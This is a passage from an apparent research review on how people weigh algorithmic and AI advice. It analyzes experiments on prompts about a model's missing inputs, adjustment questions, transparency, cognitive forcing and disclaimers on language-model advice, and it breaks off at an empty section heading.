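Holstein and colleagues report no double counting in the test. However, they found that the prompts changed how less experienced people used heating during training. They take this as a sign that a prompt tempts people to use a fact because the model lacks it. In their account, participants then learned from feedback that heating wasn't useful.

The coefficients in the paper's appendix seem to show the opposite. In training, less experienced people without a prompt had a coefficient of 0.146 on heating. The interaction was −0.093 for the single notice and −0.102 for the reminders, which leaves coefficients of about 0.05 and 0.04. So people who knew that the model lacked this fact used the fact less than people who didn't know. The notice may have drawn their attention to the other two missing facts, which were more useful. Only two training houses had unusual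 heating, so some other peculiarity of those houses could also explain the result.

During training, while they were still getting feedback, less experienced people who saw the reminders followed the model's prediction more closely than those who saw no prompt, by 0.078 (standard error 0.034). This counts against the idea that reminders simply make people distrust a model, although the difference did not last into the test.

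### How much the null result rules out

The effect of repeated reminders on accuracy was not significant, but the data rule out a large harm much more firmly than they rule out a benefit. The reminder group's lead over the model was $2,760 larger than the control group's. This difference corresponds to the coefficient of −0.030, so one unit is worth about $92,000. The 95 percent interval for the reminders therefore runs from about $6,200 less error to $700 more. If *ρ* is 0.1, the interval widens to between $7,700 less and $2,200 more. A $7,700 reduction in error would add more than 40 percent to the control group's lead over the model.

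The largest estimate in the table is also for the reminders, among experienced people. It is −0.087, which would correspond to about $8,000 per house on the same scale. The estimate is too imprecise to rely on because each group had so few people. The obvious next step would be a follow-up with several hundred experienced people.

Holstein and colleagues point out that feedback probably taught the control group much the same lesson as the prompts, so the prompts might have done little in this experiment even if they work elsewhere. One participant who saw no prompt described going above the model's prediction when the ratings were above 6, and below it otherwise. When asked how they had made their estimates, 80 percent of people across all three groups mentioned at least one of the missing facts. Sixty-two percent mentioned the bathrooms and 51 percent the material rating, but only 4 percent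 the heating. The screen showed only eight facts, so people could quickly notice which ones explained the model's errors.

A call screener in Allegheny County has no such opportunity. She has far more facts to look through and may not learn the outcome for two years. Holstein and colleagues expect that prompts might help more in settings like this. They might also do more harm, because nobody would correct a screener who responded to the prompt by adjusting every score upwards. The experiment cannot test either possibility because all three groups got feedback. A version without the training phase, or with training but no sale prices, would be easy to run.

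The payment scheme may also have encouraged people to depart from the model's figure. Everyone received $6, and the most accurate 10 percent received another $6. A participant who stays near the model's figure is unlikely to finish in the top 10 percent, so she has a reason to gamble on her own view even when she has little to support it. All three groups had the same scheme, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it adds noise and counteracts any prompt that tells people when to keep the model's figure.

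The yellow highlighting alone may have produced any effect the reminders had, even without the message. Some participants may have considered why certain facts were marked, as sophisticated readers do in Guo and Spiess's model, and concluded that those facts were important. They would have been right, because the researchers had withheld the three most predictive facts from the house price model. In most organizations, a designer has to guess which gaps matter, and highlighting the wrong ones could draw attention away from useful information. A fourth group that saw the same yellow marks with no mention of the house price model would have separated the effect of the highlighting from that of the message.

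### Later studies

The paper by Holstein and colleagues had 36 citations in the Scopus database by July 2026, but no direct replication appears to have been published. In most of the later experiments that come closest, all participants were told what information the model lacked, so these experiments cannot show the effect of telling them.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire with the help of a language model. For the first 20 candidates, the person and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the person also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other ratings in the formula that determined the outcomes. Before this second part, everyone learned that the AI did not have the new rating and practiced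 again on ten past decisions that now included it. Participants gave their own answer before they saw each recommendation, and they got no feedback between candidates.

Among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, final accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points in the second part, and agreement with the AI fell from 88.7 to 77.3 percent. People can evidently use private information well without feedback on each case, at least when they have a few past examples to learn from. The notice, the practice and the new rating may each have contributed to the improvement, and the design does not separate their effects.

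Chen and colleagues did vary whether people saw the AI's reasoning before its recommendation. Accuracy rose less in the second part when people saw the reasoning than when they did not, by 16.2 points with a short version and 15.0 with a long one. Agreement with the AI also fell less, by about 9 points in both groups. So a person can know exactly what an AI is missing and still rely on it more after reading a fluent argument based on the remaining facts. Part of the difference in accuracy gains arose because people who saw the reasoning did slightly better in the first part, when following the AI was usually right. For designers of language-model assistants, which commonly display their reasoning, the result suggests that other content on the screen can weaken the effect of a notice about missing information.

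McLaughlin and Spiess also ran a hiring game, in which participants knew the role to be filled and the algorithm knew the candidate's personality type. The decision screen reminded participants that they knew the role and the algorithm did not. This reminder was part of the setup for a study of recommendation algorithms, and the researchers did not set out to test it.

Guo and colleagues' experiment on highlighted explanations used the same Ames data and avoided several of the weaknesses described above. Its 421 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses alone, then revised their estimates with a model's help. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, and each person's bonus depended on the size of their errors instead of their rank. But the highlighting was meant to direct people towards what the model could add instead of towards their own information.

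To give one model information that participants lacked, the researchers disguised two of the six facts on the screen, the year of remodeling and the material rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One model could use these two facts and the other could not. With the first model, a standard explanation with highlighting cut people's average percentage error by 6.94 points, compared with 5.96 points for the prediction alone and 5.88 for the standard explanation alone. With the second model, which used only facts that participants could read for themselves, the highlighted version cut error by only 5.31 points. The average reduction for that model across all three kinds of display was 5.96 points, so if the groups were about equal in size, the reduction for the two displays without highlighting must have averaged roughly 6.3. Highlighting seems to have helped when it drew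 attention to information that people lacked, and to have made the reduction in error slightly smaller when it drew attention to facts they had already taken into account.

Two other studies made people do more than read a notice. *AI help me think but for myself* tested an AI that built on users' own reasons for their investment decisions. This led to slightly better outcomes than an AI that only made recommendations, but the recommending AI took less mental effort to use and offered people more new ideas. An AI that builds on users' reasons can use their private information in its advice, if they think to mention it.

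*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023), also from Holstein's group, tested practice instead of prompts. In a randomized online experiment, novices practiced screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's prediction. After practice, they disagreed with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers, and their written explanations showed that they used the case narratives, which the AI did not have, to decide when to rely on it. The study compared novices with experienced workers because child welfare has no reliable record of the right answers to score people against. The results show that practice can teach novices to use information the AI lacks much as experienced workers do, but experienced workers may have bad habits, which the novices would have learned too.

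## Experiments that name the model's inputs or ask only for an adjustment

People may give a model the same weight in every case because they don't know what information it already uses, or because they habitually average its prediction with their own. The house price experiment provides little evidence on this, because even participants who saw no prompt used the relevant facts that the model lacked. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied the question in a much simpler task. In the three experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (*Management Science*, 2026), participants predicted demand for products and could consult an algorithm's prediction for each one. The algorithm used a single number, Feature A, which participants also saw along with a private number.

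### One weight for two kinds of product

In the first experiment, 359 people made predictions for 20 products. One group had only products for which the private number mattered little, another had only products for which it mattered a lot, and a mixed group had both kinds.

Only the mixed group needed to vary the algorithm's weight from product to product, but it gave the algorithm about the same weight in both kinds of case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong estimate that this constant weighting increases prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

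The other groups faced the same kinds of product as the mixed group but didn't have to switch between them, so the comparison separates difficulty with switching from a failure to understand what the private number was worth. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed group also had less practice with each kind (ten products instead of 20, if split evenly), which could explain some of its extra error. The near-equal weights are better evidence than the error, since they measure what people did rather than how well it turned out.

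Constant weighting may also have been reasonable here, since nobody had told participants which numbers the algorithm used.

### Naming the one input

In the second experiment, with 521 people, some participants read one sentence saying that the algorithm used only Feature A, and they saw a reminder with each product. This feature transparency alone reduced prediction error by 25 percent.

The regression in the paper implies these average weights on the algorithm:

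| | Private number matters little | Private number matters a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.325 |
| "Uses only Feature A" | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.315 |
| Change | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The average hardly moved, although error fell by a quarter.

The effect on selectivity is the difference between the two changes, −0.18. The earlier sample size calculations used this estimate and its standard error of 0.035. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.25 to −0.11, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

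The weights also show that constant weighting is only a tendency. Even without the message, people gave the algorithm 0.09 less weight when their private number mattered a lot. The message tripled that gap to 0.27.

Another group read a sentence about the size of the algorithm's training data set, but this did not significantly reduce error. This is expected, because the size of the data set is no reason to treat one product differently from another. The result also makes it less likely that the Feature A sentence worked merely by giving people something to read about the algorithm, though a direct comparison of the two sentences would be stronger evidence.

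How much of the 25 percent came from the change in weights depends on how badly people misread Feature A when they made their own estimates. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the private number is worth 75 units for half the products and 3 for the rest. If people typically misread the shared information by 30 units, moving from the first row of weights to the second lowers their typical error from 25.2 to 23.0, or about 8 percent. If they typically misread it by only 10, the same change lowers their error from 16.3 to 11.9, or 27 percent. So the new weights could explain the whole improvement or only a third of it.

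Any remaining effect would have to come from people who stopped averaging. When participants described how they had made their predictions, those who had read about Feature A were less likely to say they had averaged their own number with the algorithm's, and more likely to say they had started from the algorithm's number and adjusted it. Such self-reports need caution, because most people in the urn experiments said that they had treated their partner's draws like their own when they hadn't. But these participants had no obvious reason to claim one method over the other, and the change in their accounts fits the change in their predictions.

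A switch in method by a minority could by itself produce the averages in the table. In the earlier example of the buyer, someone who starts from the model's figure and adds her own allowance has a weight of −0.33 when her private information is valuable and 0.93 when it isn't. If about 15 percent of people had switched from the averages in the first row to these two weights, and everyone else had carried on as before, the group averages would have moved to roughly the second row, assuming untrimmed weights. Such a switch can't fully explain what happened, because even if 15 percent of people stopped making errors altogether, the average error would fall by only 15 percent. Individual weights would be more informative than the averages here, because they could show whether the prompt changed the method of one person in seven or shifted everybody slightly, and those two results call for different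 next steps.

Whichever participants changed their weights, most of the remaining room for improvement was in cases where people had little to add. When private information is worth almost nothing, the best weight on the algorithm's prediction is usually close to 1, because the person's prediction differs only where she misreads information they both have. The prompted group's weight went from 0.37 to 0.45. These people knew that the algorithm used Feature A and had a private number that hardly mattered, yet they moved less than halfway to its prediction, which ignorance of the inputs cannot explain. They may have overrated their own reading of Feature A or split the difference out of habit.

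### Deviating only for private information

The third experiment was designed to end people's habit of weighting the advice. Their instructions were to deviate from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34 percent.

This message is stronger than those in the house price experiment because it prescribes a method. People who follow it discard their misreading of information that they and the model both have, and keep their full adjustment for what only they know.

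The 25 and 34 percent reductions come from separate experiments with different people, so the nine-point difference between them does not measure the effect of the instruction. If both are reductions from the error of people who had no help, 75 percent of that error remained with the Feature A sentence and 66 percent with the instruction. The instruction would then have reduced the remaining error by about another 12 percent.

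That is useful but well short of what the method allows. With a private number worth 75 or 3 units and typical misreadings of 30, people who use the control group's weights have a typical error of 25.2. Choosing the best possible weight for each product would reduce it to 19.8. Starting from the algorithm's figure and adding an allowance that is a fifth too small would reduce it to 10.6, which is 58 percent below the control group's error. Real participants may have followed the instruction only some of the time, or they may have made larger errors in judging what their private number was worth. Telling people which information to use does not correct such errors.

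The instruction also works only if the algorithm uses shared information better than the person does, as it does in the demand task. But in the chest X-ray study described earlier, radiologists with no private information corrected a group of algorithms by reading the same images differently. Had they followed a rule to deviate only for private facts, they would have accepted those errors. The same problem arises when a forecasting model is out of date. If customers have stopped responding to price cuts since the model's last update, a buyer who notices this in the sales figures should override the forecast, even though the figures are shared information.

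An organization could use its own records to find out which situation it is in. It would check whether predictions got better or worse when people overrode the model without citing any fact the model lacked. If the predictions got worse, the instruction is safe to give.

### Asking for the adjustment itself

A designer can change the question so that only one method of answering fits it, instead of instructing people to change their method. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) asked people to give the algorithm an adjustment to its forecast, called the private information adjustment, instead of a whole forecast of their own.

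Suppose a buyer forecasts demand for the same product on Monday and again on Thursday. Past sales point to demand of 211, and she thinks a local festival will add 60. On Monday she estimates 196 from the sales figures, so she forecasts 256. On Thursday she estimates 226 from the same figures, so she forecasts 286. The algorithm subtracts 211 from each forecast and attributes the rest to the festival, which gives an effect of 45 on Monday and 75 on Thursday. Her opinion of the festival was the same both days, and the difference is noise from her reading of the sales figures, which the algorithm had already analyzed more accurately.

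Had the algorithm asked for an adjustment, she would have said 60 both times.

If she had read the sales as 196 on both days, the direct forecast would have worked just as well, because the algorithm would learn from her past forecasts that they are 15 too low and correct for it. So the advantage of the adjustment question depends on people being inconsistent, because the algorithm can't separate random errors from private information.

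The formulas given earlier can be used to quantify this. Suppose the value of a person's private information is typically 30 units, up or down, and her random error is 10 units in judging it and 30 in handling the shared information. An algorithm that gets no human input has a typical error of 30 units. The error falls to 21.8 if the algorithm gets her full forecast and scales it suitably, and to 9.5 if it gets her adjustment instead. If her random error in judging her private information were 60 rather than 10, the algorithm's error would be 27.4 with her full forecast and 26.8 with her adjustment, so the choice between the two questions would barely matter.

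Ibrahim, Kim and Tong tested these predictions in controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The results supported the predictions about both the advantage of adjustments over full forecasts and how that advantage varies with the two kinds of random error.

An interface that adds the person's number to the forecast without scaling it first loses some protection against noise. The loss is small in the example where her random error is 10, because the typical miss rises only from 9.5 to 10. If her random error were 30, adding her raw number would give a typical miss of 30, which is no better than using the forecast alone, while adding half her number would reduce the miss to 21.2. The question gets cleaner information from people, but someone still has to know how accurate that information is in order to scale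 it well.

The scaling needs a record of each person's past adjustments and what happened after them. A retailer collects one within weeks. For a new employee, the scaling could start from her colleagues' average. Where outcomes take years, as at the child protection hotline, scaling would be impossible for a long time, and the answer might be more useful as a note to the supervisor than as an input to the score.

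She also has to know what the algorithm leaves out to answer the question correctly. If she doesn't, she will include effects that it has already captured. In practice, the adjustment question should therefore come with the list of inputs, but researchers would need to vary the two separately in a trial to learn what each contributes.

### When the method seems too simple

A sentence about a model's inputs can also change what people think of the model as a whole. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which it lowered people's opinion of the model.

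Of 450 undergraduates in an operations management class, 94.9 percent said they would want to know how an algorithm worked before using its advice on a managerial task. Students in the same class decided which spare parts to stock under a weight limit. They all received the same advice, which came from a procedure that keeps picking the part with the most value for its weight until no more will fit. The advice was the best possible for these problems. Students who learned how the procedure worked followed the advice less often than students who didn't.

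The main experiment had 509 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk. For each of ten products, they saw a chart of demand over ten periods, forecast the next period, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. One group was told only that an algorithm had made the forecast. Another was told that it was the average of the last ten periods. For the third group, the algorithm was a neural network, and the explanation included the calculations needed to reproduce its output. All three groups received the same forecasts.

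| | No explanation | Average of ten periods | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least, and their error was 21 percent higher than that of people who got no explanation. The decrease in error with the neural network was not statistically significant. Everyone would have done far better by copying the advice, which had an average error of 66.2.

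Yet the average was the right method, because demand in the experiment fluctuated around a constant level, and nothing predicts such a series better than its mean. Haubitz and colleagues think that people expect an algorithm to be more sophisticated and discount its advice when they find a calculation they could do themselves. Participants rated whether the algorithm's complexity suited the task, where 4 meant that it did and lower ratings meant it was too simple. Each point below 4 was associated with about 15 percentage points less weight on the algorithm's advice. Ratings above 4, which meant the algorithm seemed too complex, made no difference.

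The ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because only the descriptions were randomly assigned. Participants gave their ratings after finishing their forecasts, and somebody who had ignored the advice might well justify that by calling the algorithm too simple.

In the demand experiment, telling people "The algorithm uses only Feature A" raised the weight they put on the algorithm from 0.37 to 0.45 for products where the private number mattered little. If the sentence had only made the algorithm seem crude, the weight would have fallen. Either people did not take the sentence as a sign of crudeness, or they did and its other effects were larger.

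Two differences between the experiments could account for this. First, Haubitz and colleagues described a method, while the Feature A sentence described only an input. Second, their participants had no private information. They saw the same ten periods as the algorithm, so learning what it used could not tell them when to depart from its advice, and giving that advice less weight only hurt their performance. Haubitz and colleagues identify the case where the person and the algorithm hold complementary information as a question for later research.

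The risk is greatest for simple models. Many firms forecast demand with something close to a moving average, and an honest list of its inputs would have one item. People who read such a list may conclude that the model doesn't know about events such as a festival, which is useful, but also that it isn't very good, which may be false. A designer could try to prevent the second conclusion by explaining why one input is enough, for example that no other method does better than a moving average for products with steady sales. None of these experiments tested such an explanation.

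### Telling people that an assistant knows more

The messages so far describe the limits of a model's information, but one in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) does the reverse. In the study, 69 students on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. After a first forecast, they saw a recommendation from "enterprise AI", described as the city's decision-support system. In ten of the rounds, they could also get one from "personal AI", described as an outside assistant, by typing a code of four to ten characters within a time limit of eight or ten seconds.

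These ten rounds came in five pairs. In one round of each pair, a cue described the personal AI as drawing on the participant's previous rounds. The order was random. The researchers used no live assistant and had fixed the recommendations in advance, so the cue changed what people believed about the source of the numbers but not the numbers themselves.

Their theory predicts how such a belief should change the weight a manager gives each forecast. Suppose she trusts her own forecast, the enterprise AI and the personal AI equally, and gives each a third of the weight. Then she comes to believe that half of her uncertainty concerns facts about herself that only the personal AI can use. Under their formulas, the weight on the personal AI rises to 45 percent, the weight on the enterprise AI falls to 18 percent and her own forecast gets 36 percent. This change is right if the personal AI really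 has those facts. In the game it didn't, so any increase in its weight would have been unjustified.

The paper does not report whether the cue changed how often people obtained the advice or how they used it, because it does not compare rounds with and without the cue. The data could support a rough comparison. Participants obtained the personal AI's recommendation in 253 of the 690 rounds that required a code, or 37 percent. The rate ranged from 51 percent with the shortest code to 20 percent with the longest code and the shorter time limit. Half of the 690 rounds had the cue, which is enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, and probably a smaller one, because each person played rounds both with and without it. The last twelve rounds cannot be used for this comparison because the cue was always on.

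A null result would also need careful interpretation, because participants learned the true outcome after each round and could discover that the cue did not signal better advice. Users of a real assistant advertised as remembering past conversations seldom get such clear feedback.

Weights from different studies may not be comparable, because they depend on the method of calculation. In the same paper, when enterprise AI was the only source, the least-squares method described earlier gave it a weight of 0.65, while averaging the ratios gave 0.38. The difference between the 49 percent in the study by Haubitz and colleagues and the roughly 0.33 in the Feature A experiment therefore does not show that one set of participants trusted algorithms more. Comparing groups within one experiment, all measured in the same way, is safer.

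### Why the demand task and the house prices gave different answers

The Feature A sentence reduced error by a quarter. The reminders in the house price experiment had similar content and also appeared with every case, but they had no significant effect. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since the house price estimate was compatible with a worthwhile benefit. The tasks also differed in ways that made it much easier for a prompt to reduce error in the demand task.

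The private number in the demand task was independent of Feature A. A participant who learned that the algorithm used only Feature A could therefore conclude that it had captured none of the variation in her number, and use it in full. The three facts missing from the house price model were correlated with the facts it had. There, "the model doesn't have this" is true of the input and misleading about the signal. The earlier formulas for double counting show how much depends on this. They give the effect on typical error when a person learns that a fact is missing and adjusts for all of it:

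| Correlation between the missing fact and the model's input | Change in typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | −100% |
| 0.5 | −42% |
| 0.8 | +33% |

Believing the same sentence and acting on it in the same way eliminates the error in one world and increases it by a third in another.

Participants in the demand task also had only one private fact to consider, a single number. Because the task had only two features, once they were told which one the algorithm used, they also knew which one it lacked. In the house price task, people had to convert a quality rating, the number of bathrooms and the type of heating into dollars, then decide how much attention each deserved.

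The experiments also differed in how they chose cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong chose products that differed sharply in the value of private information, which is the condition under which selective reliance helps. The house price researchers balanced their houses by the direction in which the missing facts moved the prediction, which did not create a clear contrast between houses where those facts mattered and houses where they didn't.

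One could look for that contrast in the existing data. The eight-fact model's prediction minus the five-fact model's prediction estimates how much the missing facts mattered for each house. If reminders help people to be selective, error should fall mostly for the houses where this difference is large, and people should stay closer to the model's figure where it is small. With only 12 test houses the analysis would be rough, but it would test selectivity more directly than the overall change in error does.

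Real tasks fall somewhere between the demand task and the house price task. A planner may know about next week's promotion while using a forecast built from ordinary weeks. This is a single fact that the model could hardly have inferred, and its effect is large in some weeks and zero in the rest. A one-sentence prompt on her screen might have much of the effect it had in the demand task. The call screener knows many facts about a family, but they are hard to quantify and closely related to the records used to compute the score, so the house price experiment is a better guide to her case.

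## Experiments with general prompts to think before accepting advice

The prompts described so far tell people something about the model's information or ask them to compare it with their own. Designers cannot always write such a prompt, especially for a language-model assistant. A simpler option is to make people stop and think, without telling them what to think about.

A prompt to think before accepting advice may just make people accept less advice of every kind, so researchers have to measure separately how people use good and bad advice.

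### Considering the opposite and giving reasons

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested instructions to think harder on supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Participants read two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one with evidence on each side. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study that contradicts them, and come away more convinced of what they already believed. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not change this. The bias disappeared in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

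A specific question can therefore work when a general request to be careful does not. But when one of the two opinions comes from a model, "the opposite" is ambiguous. Suppose the hotline score is high and the screener thinks the case is minor. Asking her why the score might be wrong will probably lead her to find reasons to keep her own view, while asking why she might be wrong will move her towards the score. Each wording pushes people in one direction in every case, which is also the weakness of "trust it less" and "trust it more". A question closer to the original would be whether she would find the caller's story equally reassuring if the score had been low.

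Asking people for reasons can also make their judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who had not analyzed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on qualities that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit the reasons they have given.

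These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Readers misjudged the evidence on the death penalty, which was already in words, because they favored one answer. In the jam study, the evidence was a taste, and the students who did not analyze it judged it fairly well. A call screener can therefore safely examine what a caller claims, but may do worse if she has to justify her impression of the caller's voice.

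### Delaying the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it can be a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people on Mechanical Turk pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but on one question in four it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

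In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, enter their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two designs. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the figures above it.

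| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps made people accept wrong advice a quarter less often. On questions where the advice was wrong, these people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and accuracy over all the questions hardly changed.

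The last row suggests why. Accuracy rose by 19 points where the AI was wrong but seems to have fallen by about 5 where it was right, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. People may still have become somewhat better at choosing which advice to follow. If they had become 16 points less likely to follow any advice, their accuracy where the AI was right would have fallen by about 10 points, since people who reject right advice still find the answer themselves about 40 percent of the time. But the estimated 5-point fall has a standard error of about 4 points, so the results are also compatible with a general fall in reliance.

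By these estimates, such a step improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the step would lower accuracy by two or three points. A prompt that makes people generally more cautious therefore becomes less useful as models improve, unless people also get better at spotting the remaining errors.

The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show whether people benefited from forming their own answer or just from seeing the advice later. Some people who were given the button may never have looked at the advice.

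Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people disliked the designs that helped them most, though the evidence is mixed. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system were not significant. The stronger support comes from correlations showing that people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. That would happen with any design, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it, so it doesn't show that the forcing steps made people like the system less.

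Forcing plausibly helps people more if they enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition, but this experiment is weak evidence for that difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2 to 11 percent in the group with high need for cognition and from 3 to 6 percent in the low group. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains is about 6 points with a standard error of about 4. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group.

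### Disclaimers and friction with a language model

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to advice from the language model GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people online. Each person answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time by design.

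One group saw the advice followed by a disclaimer asking them to verify it and adapt it to their problem because "I may not have complete information about your context". For another group, the words the model was least certain of appeared in red or pink. A third group got an argument or calculation that left out the answer, so they had to work out what the model recommended. The control group saw the plain advice.

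The table shows how often people switched to the model's LSAT answer when it differed from their own. Advice counts as good if it would have corrected a wrong answer and bad if it would not have helped.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
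| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting reduced the use of good and bad advice by similar amounts, so it lowered reliance in general. The implied answer reduced the use of bad advice more than the use of good advice, but the estimate for good advice was too uncertain to say how much more. Only the disclaimer both increased the use of good advice and reduced the use of bad advice.

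Bo and colleagues measure selection by dividing the first rate by the second, and the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (*p* = 0.04). But the ratio can also rise when people follow less advice of both kinds. If people in the control group had followed each kind 20 points less often, their ratio would have risen from about 1.18 to 1.28 without any better selection. The difference between the rates would have stayed the same. The disclaimer increased that difference by 17 points, with a standard error of roughly 11 points if each answer counts as independent. Of the study's 12 comparisons of the ratio, only the disclaimer's was significant, and no change to the advice significantly altered the accuracy of final answers.

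There was no sign in the jar task that the disclaimer helped people choose which advice to follow. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the disclaimer lowered the use of good advice from 80 to 74 percent and of bad advice from 61 to 53 percent. People who had to finish the calculation themselves followed good and bad advice equally often, at 45 percent each. They may have skipped the arithmetic when they were satisfied with their own guess, and that satisfaction has little to do with whether the advice was good.

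The person and the model had the same text for the LSAT questions, so the model was not missing any context. The disclaimer sounds like a reflection prompt because it warns that the model may lack context, but if it helped people here, it probably did so by prompting them to reread the text. Its effect on people with private information is unknown, and it does not identify which of their facts the model lacks.

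Another encouraging result is that, on the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice. In the experiment as a whole, by contrast, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one. Someone who remains unsure after taking bad advice is at least more likely to check it later.

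Because everyone answered first, the experiment measures only what the three changes add for people who have already thought about the question. Many people ask an assistant before forming a view, and they may respond differently.

A shorter warning seems to do even less. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of whether people notice and check false statements from AI systems. They find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study they cite by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

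This contrast favors specific prompts. People already know that an AI can be wrong, so the general warning gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another, while a description of typical failures or a list of missing inputs does. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies record only whether people relied on the advice, not whether they became suspicious or checked anything. So when a warning fails, it is hard to tell whether people ignored it or checked the answer and missed the error.

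### Questions about an AI's plan

Many language-model tools now show users a plan of their steps before producing a document. Users can check the plan for mistakes, but they may approve it without much thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for this situation with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted a mistake in each of three plans, and each draft followed its plan.

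People first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and described the assumptions behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted people as relying too much on the AI if they accepted work that contained a mistake, and too little if they rejected work that didn't.

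Overreliance was least common in the group asked about assumptions and most common in the group asked "what if". These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group asked no question, so the experiment is better evidence about which question to ask than about whether to ask one. Answering both questions did not help more than answering only the one about assumptions, although people rated the pair as more helpful.

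The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of rejecting sound work, and the group with no question had the highest. These differences were not significant, but general caution would have produced the opposite pattern. If the differences are real, the question about assumptions helped people choose which work to accept.

A second analysis in the paper seems to contradict the unadjusted results. It adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, and gives accuracy rates of 33 percent for the assumptions group, 52 percent for the group with no question and 58 percent for the "what if" group. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with the unadjusted results, though the order of the groups is reversed. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted model predicts errors and they labeled them as correct answers. The model also makes the tasks with planted mistakes look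 easier, although people were less accurate on them. If the labels are reversed, the assumptions group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no question, and the case for the prompt is stronger than Ghosh and colleagues claim. If the labels are right, the prompt made people less accurate. The researchers could settle this by checking how they coded one variable.

The two questions differed in the information they gave people as well as in the kind of thinking they prompted. A language model had written the answer options for the assumptions question, so people saw plausible assumptions behind the step they picked, along with one false option. The "what if" question was a fixed template. The extra information about the plan may have helped the first group more than reflecting did.

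The question about assumptions is also close to asking who knows what. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant who did not know how to begin checking a draft went back to the plan after this question and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that the task had not supplied. Asking "What if this step failed?" does not reveal this, because a plan can look robust even if it rests on a false assumption. Nobody can write a list of inputs for an assistant, so "What is it taking for granted?" may be a practical substitute for its users.

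### Time, repetition and advice withheld

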